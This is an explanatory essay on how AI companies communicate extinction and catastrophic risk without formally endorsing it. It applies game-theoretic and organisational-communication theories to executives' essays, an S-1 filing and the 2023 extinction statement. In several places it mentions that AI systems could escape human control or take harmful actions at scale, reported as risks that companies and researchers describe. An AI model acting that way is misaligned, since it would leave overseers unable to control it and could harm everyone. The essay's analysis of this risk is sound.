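# How AI companies communicate catastrophic risk without formally endorsing the claims

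## What it means for a company to endorse a risk claim

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, their executives and employees have warned repeatedly that the technology could cause a catastrophe, up to the death of everyone on Earth. The companies have seldom made that warning an official position, meaning a claim stated in the company's own name through a channel it uses to speak for itself. Most of the warnings appear in executives' essays, researchers' personal posts, open letters and cautiously worded blog posts. It is often hard to tell how much of a warning the company accepts.

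Four texts published between November 2025 and October 2026 carry some version of the claim that AI could kill everyone. In the bluntest, a post by an Anthropic employee, Alignment Science team leader Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the odds of extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability in AI systems as "a recipe for existential danger" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on a personal website. He included a disclaimer near the top: "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood." OpenAI's company blog post *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), which lists "OpenAI" as its author, is milder: "we treat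 the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic". In the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and outside it that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a passage ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quoted in full.

Whom a risk claim commits depends on where it appears, even if the wording is identical. In Hubinger's post, the sentence "AI could kill everyone" would commit Hubinger, and Anthropic could disown it. In Amodei's essay, it would commit Amodei, and it would commit Anthropic only so far as a chief executive speaks for the company when writing on a personal site. In a post signed "OpenAI", it could be attributed only to the company. In a prospectus, the company would answer for the sentence to investors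 and the securities regulator, provided it stated the claim as its own view rather than attributing it to others.

### The terms

Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale, from mass casualties to human extinction, though laws that use the term set their own thresholds. Existential risk is a narrower term that covers human extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a world in which people survive but can never again decide their own future. Extinction risk is the possibility that every human dies.

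Speakers move between different catastrophic outcomes when they describe AI risk. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that if developers build superintelligence without better safety methods, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die, Axios reported. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than the most gifted humans across many fields. A permanent loss of control is an existential outcome even if billions of people survive. Reporting Christiano's statement as a prediction of extinction would be inaccurate.

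The informal term p(doom) means a person's estimated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Because "comparable" is vague, people's estimates can refer to different events. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) defined p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity and gave Amodei's figure as between 10% and 25%. Axios described the 25% as Amodei's chance that things go "really, really badly", which is a looser definition with no time limit. Hubinger's similar figure covers only extinction within ten years. Audiences also interpret such figures differently. Axios observed that inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while almost nobody outside would board a plane with those odds.

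Alignment is the work of making AI systems follow human intentions and values. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to design and build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. According to Fortune (2026), the two terms often appear together because some researchers hope that self-improving systems will find better alignment methods, while many safety experts fear that the systems' other abilities will grow faster than anyone's ability to align them.

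A company must file a prospectus with the securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. In the United States, the prospectus is part of a filing called Form S-1. It includes a list of "risk factors", which *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) described as the things that could hurt shareholders' investments. So a company can list the end of the world as a risk factor, but it does so because the event would be a danger to the business.

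### Claiming, reporting, endorsing, committing

A virologist at Tarn, a hypothetical AI developer, posts, "Tarn's next model could help someone start a pandemic." If the model could not do this, the claim is false, and the virologist is the one who was wrong.

Tarn then writes in its annual report, "Some scientists, including members of our staff, have warned that models like ours could help someone start a pandemic." Tarn is only reporting the warnings, so its sentence is true as long as they exist. Tarn's directors could honestly approve it even if they thought the virologist had no credibility.

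A company endorses a risk claim when it accepts the claim as its own, so that others can attribute the claim to the company and hold the company accountable for it. Suppose an AI company called Tarn publishes the statement "We have reviewed our virologist's warning and we agree with it" under its own name. Tarn has endorsed the warning, and a journalist can now write that Tarn believes it.

Finally, Tarn announces, "We will not release the model until an outside laboratory has tested it." This is a commitment, so Tarn can keep or break it, but it isn't true or false. Tarn could make this promise without endorsing the warning, perhaps because an insurer insisted on the test. It could also endorse the warning and still release the model immediately.

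Real texts mix these acts, sometimes within a few lines. The prospectus passage about existential risk is a report, and Hubinger's post alone would make the part about concerns "within our organization" true. Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic wrote without attribution that "there is a risk that such systems could" take harmful actions at scale without human intervention. This is Anthropic's own claim, but a smaller one, since harm at scale would not necessarily threaten human survival. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, complained that existential risk appears there "briefly only in the passive voice". But Anthropic would still have been reporting if it had used the active voice and written "our researchers and others have raised concerns". Writing "we believe" would have changed its position. ABC News used similar wording in a line under its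 headline, which stated that Anthropic "says its products could pose" such a risk. The quoted passage attributes the concern to others and is about "sufficiently advanced AI systems", with no mention of Anthropic's products.

Claims and commitments are just as easy to confuse. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 post that "no one should deploy superintelligent systems" without being able to align and control them. This is a rule for everyone, and breaking it would embarrass OpenAI, but OpenAI did not promise to follow it. In contrast, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes an explicit commitment about a proposal to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to AI companies: "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now."

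Philosophers broadly agree that a group, as opposed to one of its members, can say something either by its members speaking jointly or through a spokesperson. They disagree about what else counts as group speech. Garibay Garcia, in the doctoral thesis *Groups can speak*, argues that group speech is distinguished by authority to speak on the group's behalf, and that philosophers who neglect this have misclassified individual speech as group speech. Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, adds the requirement that a group asserts something only if it explicitly presents it as true and thereby commits itself to its truth.

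A company endorses a risk claim only if someone with authority to speak for it presents the claim itself as true. OpenAI's statement that "we treat the risks … as potentially catastrophic" easily meets the condition on authority, but it is less clear whether it presents the claim as true. Read literally, it describes only how OpenAI treats the risks. Similarly, a shooting instructor who tells pupils to treat every gun as loaded has not asserted that every gun is loaded. Still, most readers will reasonably infer that OpenAI thinks the danger is real.

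A fair objection to so strict a test is that it rewards evasion. A company can convey a claim without stating it, for example by linking to an alarming essay, and then disown the claim if it becomes inconvenient. Marsili's account allows for this by distinguishing explicit statements from implications, and lying from misleading. A company that hints at something it knows to be false has misled people without lying to them. The strict test therefore shows only what the company has accepted, and we need separate evidence to determine what its audience came to believe.

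### Four questions to ask of a statement

1. Who speaks, and with what authority?
2. Where does the statement appear?
3. How is it worded?
4. What follows if it is false, or if everyone ignores it?

A job title doesn't always show whether someone is speaking for their company. Hubinger's post begins with "we" and switches to "I personally" for the number, but it doesn't make clear whether "we" means Anthropic, its researchers or people in the field. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport's response to that post and a colleague's resignation, attributes the words to the company in its title. Reporters also disagreed about who was speaking in a July 2023 post on OpenAI's website, which said superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". Engadget's *OpenAI is forming a team to rein in superintelligent AI*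 attributed the line to the organisation, while Business Insider attributed it to Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The difference is whether OpenAI itself said that its field might end humanity or two senior employees said so on its website.

A chief executive can speak personally in one sentence and for the company in the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on his personal website, Amodei wrote "I have become convinced" when discussing the need to slow down, then committed Anthropic to a specific step a few paragraphs later. It therefore makes sense to examine each sentence separately, because a company commitment in one part of a text does not turn the fears expressed elsewhere in it into company positions.

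Where and when a claim was published also helps show whether a company endorses it. A personal account, an executive's own site, a corporate blog and a securities filing run roughly from least to most official. The hardest cases fall in between, especially signed essays that a company hosts, cites or links to without stating that it accepts their claims. The date can rule out endorsement. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, but OpenAI did not yet exist and so cannot have endorsed it.

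To judge how strong a risk claim is, a reader can ask what would make it false. "AI could kill everyone" is false only if that is impossible, so both someone who puts the odds at one in a million and someone who puts them at one in two can say it. "Over 10% within the next decade" rules out much more. "Could", "potentially" and "we treat as" are hedges, words that weaken the speaker's commitment to a claim. Conditions also narrow a claim. The concern in Anthropic's prospectus is about systems that developers build and run without "appropriate safeguards, oversight, and security measures", so a reader could conclude that a careful company has little to worry about. Vague wording may be accidental, or it may be strategic ambiguity, the deliberate use of wording that different audiences can read differently.

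How much weight a statement deserves also depends partly on its consequences for whoever makes it. An employee who exaggerates loses some standing. A company that misstates something important in a prospectus can face lawsuits from investors, so it has a reason to be accurate. It also has a reason to list dangers it considers remote, because an investor who has lost money will complain about the risk it left out. A general warning in an essay may be what economists call cheap talk, a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and that nobody can verify. The promise about outside evaluators can be verified by checking whether they have access. Two months after making that promise, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with them.

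### Why a company may have no belief to state

OpenAI and Anthropic may have no single view on the risk of human extinction, because a company has no mind of its own and its employees' estimates differ. If three senior researchers put the risk at 1%, 10% and 40%, the average is 17%, which none of them believes.

A board vote does not always settle what a company believes. Suppose three directors consider two propositions: that superintelligence will arrive within ten years, and that nobody will be able to control it. The first director accepts both. The second expects superintelligence within ten years but thinks it will be controllable, and the third thinks it will be uncontrollable but further away. Each proposition passes by two votes to one, but only the first director believes the conclusion that an uncontrollable superintelligence will arrive within ten years. The board's official view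 therefore depends on whether it votes on the two propositions separately or on the conclusion.

Some people also doubt that the risk should be expressed as a single number. In the second *Pace the Frontier* essay, Amodei rejected the idea that AI development is like a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argued that the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Someone who holds that view can consider the danger grave and still see no point in a company having an official p(doom). OpenAI's 2025 post leaves the question open in another way. It describes two schools of thought, one in which AI progresses like earlier technologies and one in which superintelligence arrives at a speed humanity has never seen. OpenAI recommends policies for each without saying which future it expects.

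A company can still adopt an official position when its staff privately disagree, as companies often do, and a developer could publish the range of its researchers' estimates and say that it endorses no figure within it. Although internal disagreement explains why there is no agreed number, it does not explain silence about the disagreement. The lack of an official position also affects promises that depend on what a company believes. Amodei wrote in the November essay "I believe it is possible to build AI safely", and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The belief is Amodei's own, but the promise is made for a "we", presumably Anthropic, and takes effect only if that "we" comes to believe otherwise. Outsiders can tell whether that has happened only if Anthropic has some way of forming such a belief and makes the result public.

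A missing official position does not by itself prove concealment. A company can conceal a belief only if it has one, or at least if the people with authority over it share one and keep it from the public. A company might have no official position because of sincere uncertainty, internal disagreement, a cautious legal department or a wish not to frighten customers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, alleged something nearer to concealment, writing that "many executives and senior researchers will couch their phrasing in the press" and express fear in private, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon was in a position to hear such conversations, so the testimony is some evidence of concealment. But it concerns how individuals talk, and toning down a fear is not the same as denying it; Amodei, for example, had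 already given reporters a figure as high as 25%. Stronger evidence would be a record of the company telling different audiences different things, such as a board paper that put the odds of catastrophe at one in five in the same month that its lobbyists told legislators the danger was science fiction.

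## Why organisations leave positions unclear

Records that prove concealment are rare, and a position can be unclear for other reasons. Different scholars explain vagueness as a way to hold an organisation together, as the best a biased speaker can do, as self-protection, or as the result of a group having no single view.

### Ambiguity as a management tool

Eric Eisenberg argued in 1984 that clarity in organisational communication was neither the norm nor a sensible standard, though most teachers of the subject encouraged clarity at the time. People in organisations have several goals at once, some of them in conflict, and an unclear message can serve those goals well.

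Ambiguity can unite people who disagree. Eisenberg called this "unified diversity" and wrote that ambiguity can "foster agreement on abstractions without limiting specific interpretations" (quoted in the newsletter The Uncertainty Project). Suppose half the staff of Tarn, the hypothetical AI developer, fear human extinction, while the rest fear fraud and unemployment. All of them can work under the motto "We build AI that is safe for everyone", but a motto that named extinction would lose the support of those who fear fraud and unemployment.

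Ambiguity also makes it easier to change course. If Tarn has promised "appropriate safeguards", it can replace an outdated test with a better one, or a strict test with a lax one, and still keep its word.

Eisenberg's last argument was that ambiguity amplifies what listeners already think of a speaker, and so helps people in privileged positions to stay there. Admirers of a chief executive will read a vague statement generously, and if a critic objects, the executive can claim to have meant something harmless. *They are always ambiguous when they don't know how it will turn out* (2023), a study of how organisations practise strategic ambiguity, lists ease of denial among the benefits. The quotation in its title suggests a simpler cause of ambiguity, that leaders don't know what will happen.

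Eisenberg was writing about communication inside organisations, but later researchers applied the idea to communication with outsiders. *Strategic ambiguity in communicating public sector change* (2002), a case study of New Zealand's main science-funding agency, argues that communication staff may use ambiguity to manage the competing demands of an agency's stakeholders and to encourage a wider range of creative responses from them. *Shaping Strategic Action Through the Rhetorical Construction and Exploitation of Ambiguity*, which followed a business school's plans to expand abroad, distinguishes "protective" ambiguity, which appeals to shared values to shield particular interests, from "invitational" ambiguity, which appeals to them to get people to take part. "AI should benefit all of humanity" could be either, depending on who says it and what they do next.

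The main ethical objection to strategic ambiguity is that it gives speakers deniability, which lets them make a point without having to answer for it. *The Ethics of Strategic Ambiguity* (Paul and Strbiak, 1997) accepts that the tactic is common and valuable, but treats this deniability as a problem in its own right.

Another objection is that ambiguity can leave people unable to judge a danger they face. The fast-food chain Jack in the Box faced this charge over its response to a food-poisoning outbreak in 1993. *Consistent Questions of Ambiguity in Organizational Crisis Communication* (2000) concluded that the chain's leaders had introduced ambiguity about the evidence, their own intentions and who was responsible. This favoured the company's financial stakeholders and weakened the public's ability to deliberate. The criticism seems stronger still for catastrophic risk, because a catastrophe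 would also kill people who never buy an AI company's products.

Ambiguity may not free an organisation's staff to disagree. *Designing Discourse* (Markham, 1996) studied employees of a small design company whose managers communicated ambiguously, and questioned whether employees can speak freely when managers hold more power. If a manager alone decides what a vague instruction meant, an employee has to guess. A researcher at an AI company might likewise be unsure whether an instruction to "speak openly about risk" covers a post that puts the odds of extinction at one in ten.

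Eisenberg persuasively explains why vagueness is useful, but the account fits almost any vague sentence and cannot be used to predict how vague a given speaker will be.

### How much a biased speaker can say

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) mathematically models a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't. The sender transmits a message that nobody can verify, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The message has no other effect on either of them. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender will divide the possible truths into ranges and reveal only which range the truth lies in.

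Suppose Tarn knows how dangerous its next model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The public wants an accurate estimate, but Tarn wants that estimate to be 0.1 too high, perhaps because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. The public knows about this bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the public's estimate and the estimate that side wants.

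Tarn can't credibly report exact figures. If the public took them at face value, Tarn would report 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. If the public learned to subtract 0.1, Tarn would add 0.2. But Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that talk can be imprecise and still mean something, so the public need not ignore Tarn altogether. If the public recognises only a few possible messages, any exaggeration may be larger than Tarn would want.

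Let the messages be "low" and "high", and let Tarn switch between them when the truth is *x*. On hearing "low", the public knows only that the truth lies between 0 and *x*, so its best guess is the midpoint, *x*/2. On hearing "high", it guesses (1 + *x*)/2. When the truth is exactly *x*, Tarn must be indifferent between the messages, since otherwise it would switch somewhere else. The estimate Tarn wants at that point is *x* + 0.1, so this must lie halfway between the public's two guesses:

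*x* + 0.1 = 1/4 + *x*/2, which gives *x* = 0.3.

The public therefore infers 0.15 from "low" and 0.65 from "high". Tarn has no reason to lie about which range the truth is in. For example, if the truth is 0.2, Tarn wants the public to believe 0.3. Saying "low" puts the public's estimate 0.15 below that and saying "high" puts it 0.35 above, so Tarn says "low".

A third message is impossible when the bias is 0.1. Dean's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2017) derive the rule that each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, which here is 0.4. Three ranges would therefore need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long. The same arithmetic gives the limits for other biases.

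| How far the speaker wants to shift the estimate | Most messages that can survive | Length of the widest range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1.00 |

If an organisation sends the same message whatever it knows, the public learns nothing from it. The more the organisation's interests conflict with the public's, the more tempting it is to exaggerate. Only a bigger jump between neighbouring messages will deter exaggeration, so the organisation's language becomes coarser.

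Speakers are vaguest in the direction they want to push their audience. When Tarn wants the public more alarmed, "high" covers estimates from 0.3 to 1. If Tarn instead wanted the estimate 0.1 too low, perhaps to keep customers calm, the split would move to 0.7 and "low" would cover estimates from 0 to 0.7. A company that wants to reassure people will therefore give reassurances that contain very little information.

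This vagueness also hurts the speaker. In the two-message case, Tarn's average loss is about 0.041. If Tarn could bind itself to report the exact truth, its average loss would be only 0.01, even though Tarn wants the public to overestimate the danger and exact reports would prevent that. A company might therefore welcome outside auditors out of self-interest, since they would let it make precise claims and be believed.

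*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof that such divisions exist, but confirms the theorem and supplies a correct proof. The theory's assumptions are more doubtful for AI. The public rarely knows the size, or even the direction, of a company's bias, so it cannot work out how far to revise its beliefs after a warning. Farrell and Rabin also note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, and that it is always consistent with the theory for listeners to ignore cheap talk completely. The least realistic assumption is that Tarn knows the truth, because nobody knows the probability of human extinction the way a seller knows whether a car has been in a crash.

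### Speaking to investors, regulators and recruits at once

A frontier developer's blog post reaches investors, regulators, job candidates and the public, and the company may want each to believe something different. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyses how the presence of one audience changes what a speaker can credibly tell another.

Suppose the danger from Tarn's model is either small or large. Whichever it is, Tarn wants investors to think the danger is small. It wants the safety researchers it hopes to hire to think the danger is large, because they want to work on something that matters. The numbers below show what Tarn gains or loses when each audience believes the truth instead of the opposite.

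| | Investors | Recruits | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is small | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| The danger is great | −3 | +4 | +1 |

Tarn can't credibly tell investors or recruits anything in private, because it would always tell investors the danger is small and recruits that it is great. But if Tarn addresses both groups at once, honesty gains it 1 point whether the danger is small or great, so both can believe what it says. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. It depends on the two temptations being fairly evenly matched. If recruits' knowledge of a great danger were worth only 2 points to Tarn, it would lose 1 point by admitting the danger in public. It would then always say "small", and nobody would learn anything.

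A second audience can also make an organisation less honest with the first. Suppose Tarn gains 1 point when a regulator knows the truth, whether the danger is small or great. It can then be frank with the regulator in private. But in a public hearing that investors watch, admitting to a great danger gains Tarn 1 point with the regulator and loses it 3 with the investors, so the regulator can no longer trust what Tarn says. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and give the example of a reference letter, whose writer may be less honest if the candidate will read it.

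A company may prefer to reveal nothing even when its audience would believe an honest statement. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who will promote one of two employees and wants to keep both. The loser will leave if the boss names the winner, but both may stay in hope of promotion if the boss remains "inscrutable". Similarly, suppose that without further information Tarn's investors would assume the danger is small and its recruits would assume it is great. Tarn then gets 3 points for silence if the danger is small and 4 if it is great, compared with 1 point for honesty in either case.

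Some experimental evidence supports the general idea. Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* tested such games in a laboratory and found clear evidence that adding another audience changes how a sender communicates with a receiver.

Applying the model to real developers is harder, because it isn't obvious what they want each audience to believe. A company might want regulators to be calm and leave it alone, or alarmed enough to impose rules that burden its rivals. Customers might avoid a dangerous product or be attracted to a powerful one. Without independent evidence of what a company wants, someone could choose numbers that make the model fit almost any statement it has already made.

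### When silence counts as bad news

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap-talk models of communication with an approach that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, in which listeners can verify whatever a speaker reveals. In their models, a company can withhold information but cannot lie.

Suppose an outside laboratory gives every developer's AI model a danger score from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely, and every developer wants the public to think its score is low. Each developer can publish the laboratory's certificate of its score or keep quiet. If they all kept quiet, the public would assume the average, 3, so developers with scores of 1 or 2 would publish to show that they were safer than average. The public would then assume that the silent developers scored 4 on average, so those with a 3 would publish. The remaining 4s and 5s would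 average 4.5, so the 4s would publish too, and the public would know that any developer still silent had scored a 5.

Economists call this process unraveling. It suggests that regulators don't need to make companies disclose verifiable information, because those that stay silent will reveal themselves to be among the worst. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) reports that most theories of disclosure had by then concluded that full disclosure is optimal when companies can make credible announcements.

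Managers often withhold information, such as forecasts of annual earnings, that would change the company's share price without affecting its future earnings, even though releasing it would not help a competitor. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explained that they can do this because investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

The unraveling stops if, for example, half of the developers never sent their models to the laboratory and cannot prove it. Their models are average, with an expected score of 3. If developers with scores of 4 and 5 also stay silent, the average score of all the silent developers is about 3.4. A developer with a 4 is better off silent, because the public will assume 3.4, but a developer with a 3 still publishes. The worst scores stay hidden, and the public assumes the untested models are slightly worse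 than they are on average. If outsiders knew that nine in ten developers had been to the laboratory, developers with a 4 would publish again and only those with a 5 would stay silent.

In this example of Dye's argument, companies benefit from learning about their own dangers. Developers that took the test end up with an average public estimate of about 2.6, because they can publish good scores and hide bad ones, while untested developers stay at 3.4. The benefit depends on the public thinking that a developer may not know its score, which gives companies a reason to keep quiet about which tests they have run.

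Dye's argument fits extinction risk well. When a company publishes no estimate, outsiders can't conclude that it has an alarming one, because it may never have agreed on any. The company would also struggle to prove that it has no estimate. Posts by employees weaken this explanation a little. An estimate published by a team leader like Evan Hubinger makes it more likely that senior colleagues have at least discussed the number, although not that the company has adopted one.

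Even so, Grossman and Milgrom had in mind information that can be verified, and an extinction estimate can't be. Board minutes could prove that Tarn's directors settled on 10%, but not that 10% was correct. Safety test results are closer to the laboratory's certificate. If outsiders know that a company tested whether its model could help build a biological weapon, they have good reason to be suspicious when the company doesn't publish the results.

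### Hinting instead of stating

Vague language can also protect a speaker from hostile listeners. *The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) explains why people hint at things that everyone understands. In its example, a driver stopped for running a red light wants to bribe the police officer but doesn't know whether the officer is honest. The driver can say nothing, offer money openly, or remark that maybe it would be best "to take care of it here".

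Suppose the bribe costs $50, the ticket $200 and an arrest for bribery the equivalent of $2,000, and half of all officers are honest. Saying nothing costs $200. An open offer costs $50 if the officer is corrupt and $2,000 if the officer is honest, or $1,025 on average. A hint costs $50 if the officer is corrupt and $200 if the officer is honest and writes the ticket. The hint is the best choice because it costs $125 on average.

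Hinting at a bribe works only if a corrupt police officer will act on vaguer words than an honest one would. Pinker and colleagues showed that if both officers respond to directness in the same way, and in proportion to it, the driver should either stay silent or make an open offer. They argue that the two respond differently, because an honest officer needs proof that will stand up in court, and innocent drivers sometimes make similar remarks. *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, a later paper by Lee and Pinker, calls this the theory of the strategic speaker, who seeks plausible deniability when unsure whether a listener is cooperative or antagonistic.

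An AI company has both kinds of listener. A safety researcher needs only the gist, and could take OpenAI's phrase "potentially catastrophic" as an admission that the danger is real. A lawyer trying to show that OpenAI believed its products might kill people would find the phrase harder to use because the lawyer, like the honest officer, needs words that will stand up in court.

But people also hint when there is hardly any doubt about what they mean. Pinker and colleagues explain this with common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, the crowd can already see that the emperor is naked. When the boy shouts it, each person learns that everyone else has noticed too, so they can act together. Pinker and colleagues write that deniability "doesn't have to be plausible, only possible". Without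 a plain statement, people can carry on as before, even if a denial would convince nobody present.

Suppose every member of a legislature has read interviews in which AI executives say the technology could end humanity. Each member can still treat this as personal opinion and assume that colleagues missed it. If a company sent the legislature a letter reading "We believe our products could end humanity", every member would know that all the others had received it, and doing nothing would become awkward, even if the letter told them nothing new about the danger. This could explain why a company would let its executives make a claim in interviews and essays but not endorse it formally, even when nobody doubts what the executives think.

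The bribery example applies only partly, because a driver who hints at a bribe is hiding a definite intention, while a company that writes "potentially catastrophic" may be describing its own uncertainty exactly. Pinker and colleagues also presented their theory with a model, everyday examples and predictions for others to test, so it explains how deniability could work but doesn't measure how often companies seek it.

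### When a group cannot form a consistent view

Every explanation so far except Dye's assumes that the company has a view and is choosing how much of it to share. That assumption does not fit the three directors in the earlier example, who voted for two propositions but not for the conclusion that followed from them. List and Pettit (2002) call this predicament the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*.

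It can take a more extreme form. Suppose three members of a risk committee at Tarn agree that a new model poses a catastrophic risk only if three things are true: it could design a pandemic virus, users could get past its safeguards, and someone would try to release the virus. They vote as follows.

| | Could design a virus | Safeguards could fail | Someone would try | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
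| Biologist | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Engineer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Intelligence analyst | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member's views are consistent, and every member thinks the model does not pose a catastrophic risk. Yet a majority of the committee accepts each of the three reasons for believing that it does. If Tarn published the majority's answers, critics would rightly call them incoherent. A journalist who saw only the first three columns could report that Tarn's experts had established a catastrophic risk, and Tarn could reply that none of them believed there was one.

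List and Pettit proved that other methods share this flaw with majority voting. They considered methods that accept any combination of rational individual views, give every member equal weight and apply the same rule to every proposition. No such method can guarantee a group view that is consistent, settles every question and includes everything that logically follows from it.

Groups avoid the problem by giving something up. They can let one person decide. They can vote only on the reasons and accept the conclusion that follows, which would commit Tarn's committee to a conclusion that all its members reject. Or they can leave questions open unless a large enough majority agrees. For three connected propositions, more than two thirds must agree, which in a group of three means everyone. Under this rule the three directors would have no official position on either proposition or on the conclusion,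 even though nobody would be concealing anything.

List and Pettit's impossibility theorem is the strongest innocent explanation for a missing position, but it doesn't excuse companies entirely. List and Pettit observe that corporate bodies implicitly authorise their directors to stop the organisation from holding irrational views. A company that can settle its position on a merger, which also depends on several disputed judgments, could settle its position on catastrophic risk if it wanted to. The theorem also covers only yes-or-no judgments, not degrees of confidence. If a company averaged its researchers' probabilities for every possible outcome, the result would be consistent, so the theorem can't explain why a company has no official p(doom).

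### What the cases could confirm or contradict

These theories lead to different expectations about what developers will say and how they will behave afterwards.

| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic ambiguity (Eisenberg) | People who disagree with each other all cite the same company sentence with approval | The company corrects readers who take the sentence in a way it did not intend |
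| Cheap talk (Crawford and Sobel) | Wording becomes vaguer as the company gains more from shifting its audience's beliefs | A company with much to gain gives exact figures that nobody can check, and audiences believe them |
| Two audiences (Farrell and Gibbons) | A company's candour changes with who else is listening | The company uses the same wording in private meetings, public posts and legal filings |
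| Unraveling, with Dye's exception | Companies publish good test results and hide bad ones, unless outsiders know that the results exist | A company volunteers bad results that nobody knew it had |
| Indirect speech (Pinker and colleagues) | A company that someone asks to confirm the obvious meaning of a hint avoids saying yes or no | The company gives a plain answer |
| Group judgment (List and Pettit) | Positions are missing where senior staff disagree and present where they agree | Senior staff agree on a view and the company still does not state it |

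Comparing what a company tells different audiences in the same period is especially useful for distinguishing internal disagreement from audience management. If senior staff cannot agree, the company's position should be about equally unclear in a blog post, a private briefing and a securities filing. If the company is managing its audiences, the wording should change with the readers. But a difference in wording doesn't prove manipulation, because legal caution in a securities filing could also explain it.

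A company's reaction after an employee speaks bluntly also helps show why its position is unclear. Suppose a researcher posts that AI could kill everyone and a reporter asks the company whether it agrees. If its staff are divided, the company loses little by replying, "Our researchers disagree, and we have no official view." The theory of indirect speech predicts something more like "We have always taken safety seriously", which lets both worried and sceptical readers believe the company agrees with them.

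The cheap-talk model does not easily explain why some individuals have given exact figures. Dario Amodei has an obvious interest in what people believe about AI, yet he has given a p(doom) as high as 25%. According to the model, listeners should treat such a number as no more than a vague "high", and they may well do so. But Amodei may also have been trying to answer honestly, a possibility that a model of purely self-interested speakers leaves out.

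## The 2023 extinction statement: executives signed, corporate channels varied

On 30 May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, along with hundreds of scientists and public figures. The three companies did not sign it. The one-sentence statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..."

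### How the statement came about

Two months earlier, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others had signed an open letter asking for a six-month halt to developing more powerful AI. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) reported that Altman had criticised that letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

The new statement did not mention a pause. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, initiated it. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, gathered the signatures. Meyer reported that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said a longer text can bury its main message and "people might object to small details". Hendrycks hoped the sentence would prompt others to think about policy.

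A short preamble says people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. It adds that the statement is meant "to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take those risks seriously. This is common knowledge in Pinker and colleagues' sense.

OpenAI's signatories included Altman, chief technology officer Mira Murati and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Google DeepMind's included chief executive Demis Hassabis, co-founder Shane Legg and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim. Dario Amodei and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, signed with at least four of the company's other co-founders. The list also includes xAI co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu. Musk announced xAI only in July 2023, so they either signed later or had their job titles updated. Musk had signed the pause letter but was not among the extinction statement's original signatories.

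### Did the companies endorse it?

All the signatories are individuals, but neither the statement nor its preamble specifies whether they signed for themselves or for their employers. The list gives each person's name, job title and employer, and the organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

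The titles beside the signatures show who the signatories are and why their opinions might matter, but even a chief executive's title does not mean that the company endorsed the statement. A research scientist and a marketing-science director at Meta both signed, but the press release points out that Meta's leaders did not. Adam D'Angelo signed as both an OpenAI board member and the chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website, but his signature gives little reason to think that Quora has a position on human extinction.

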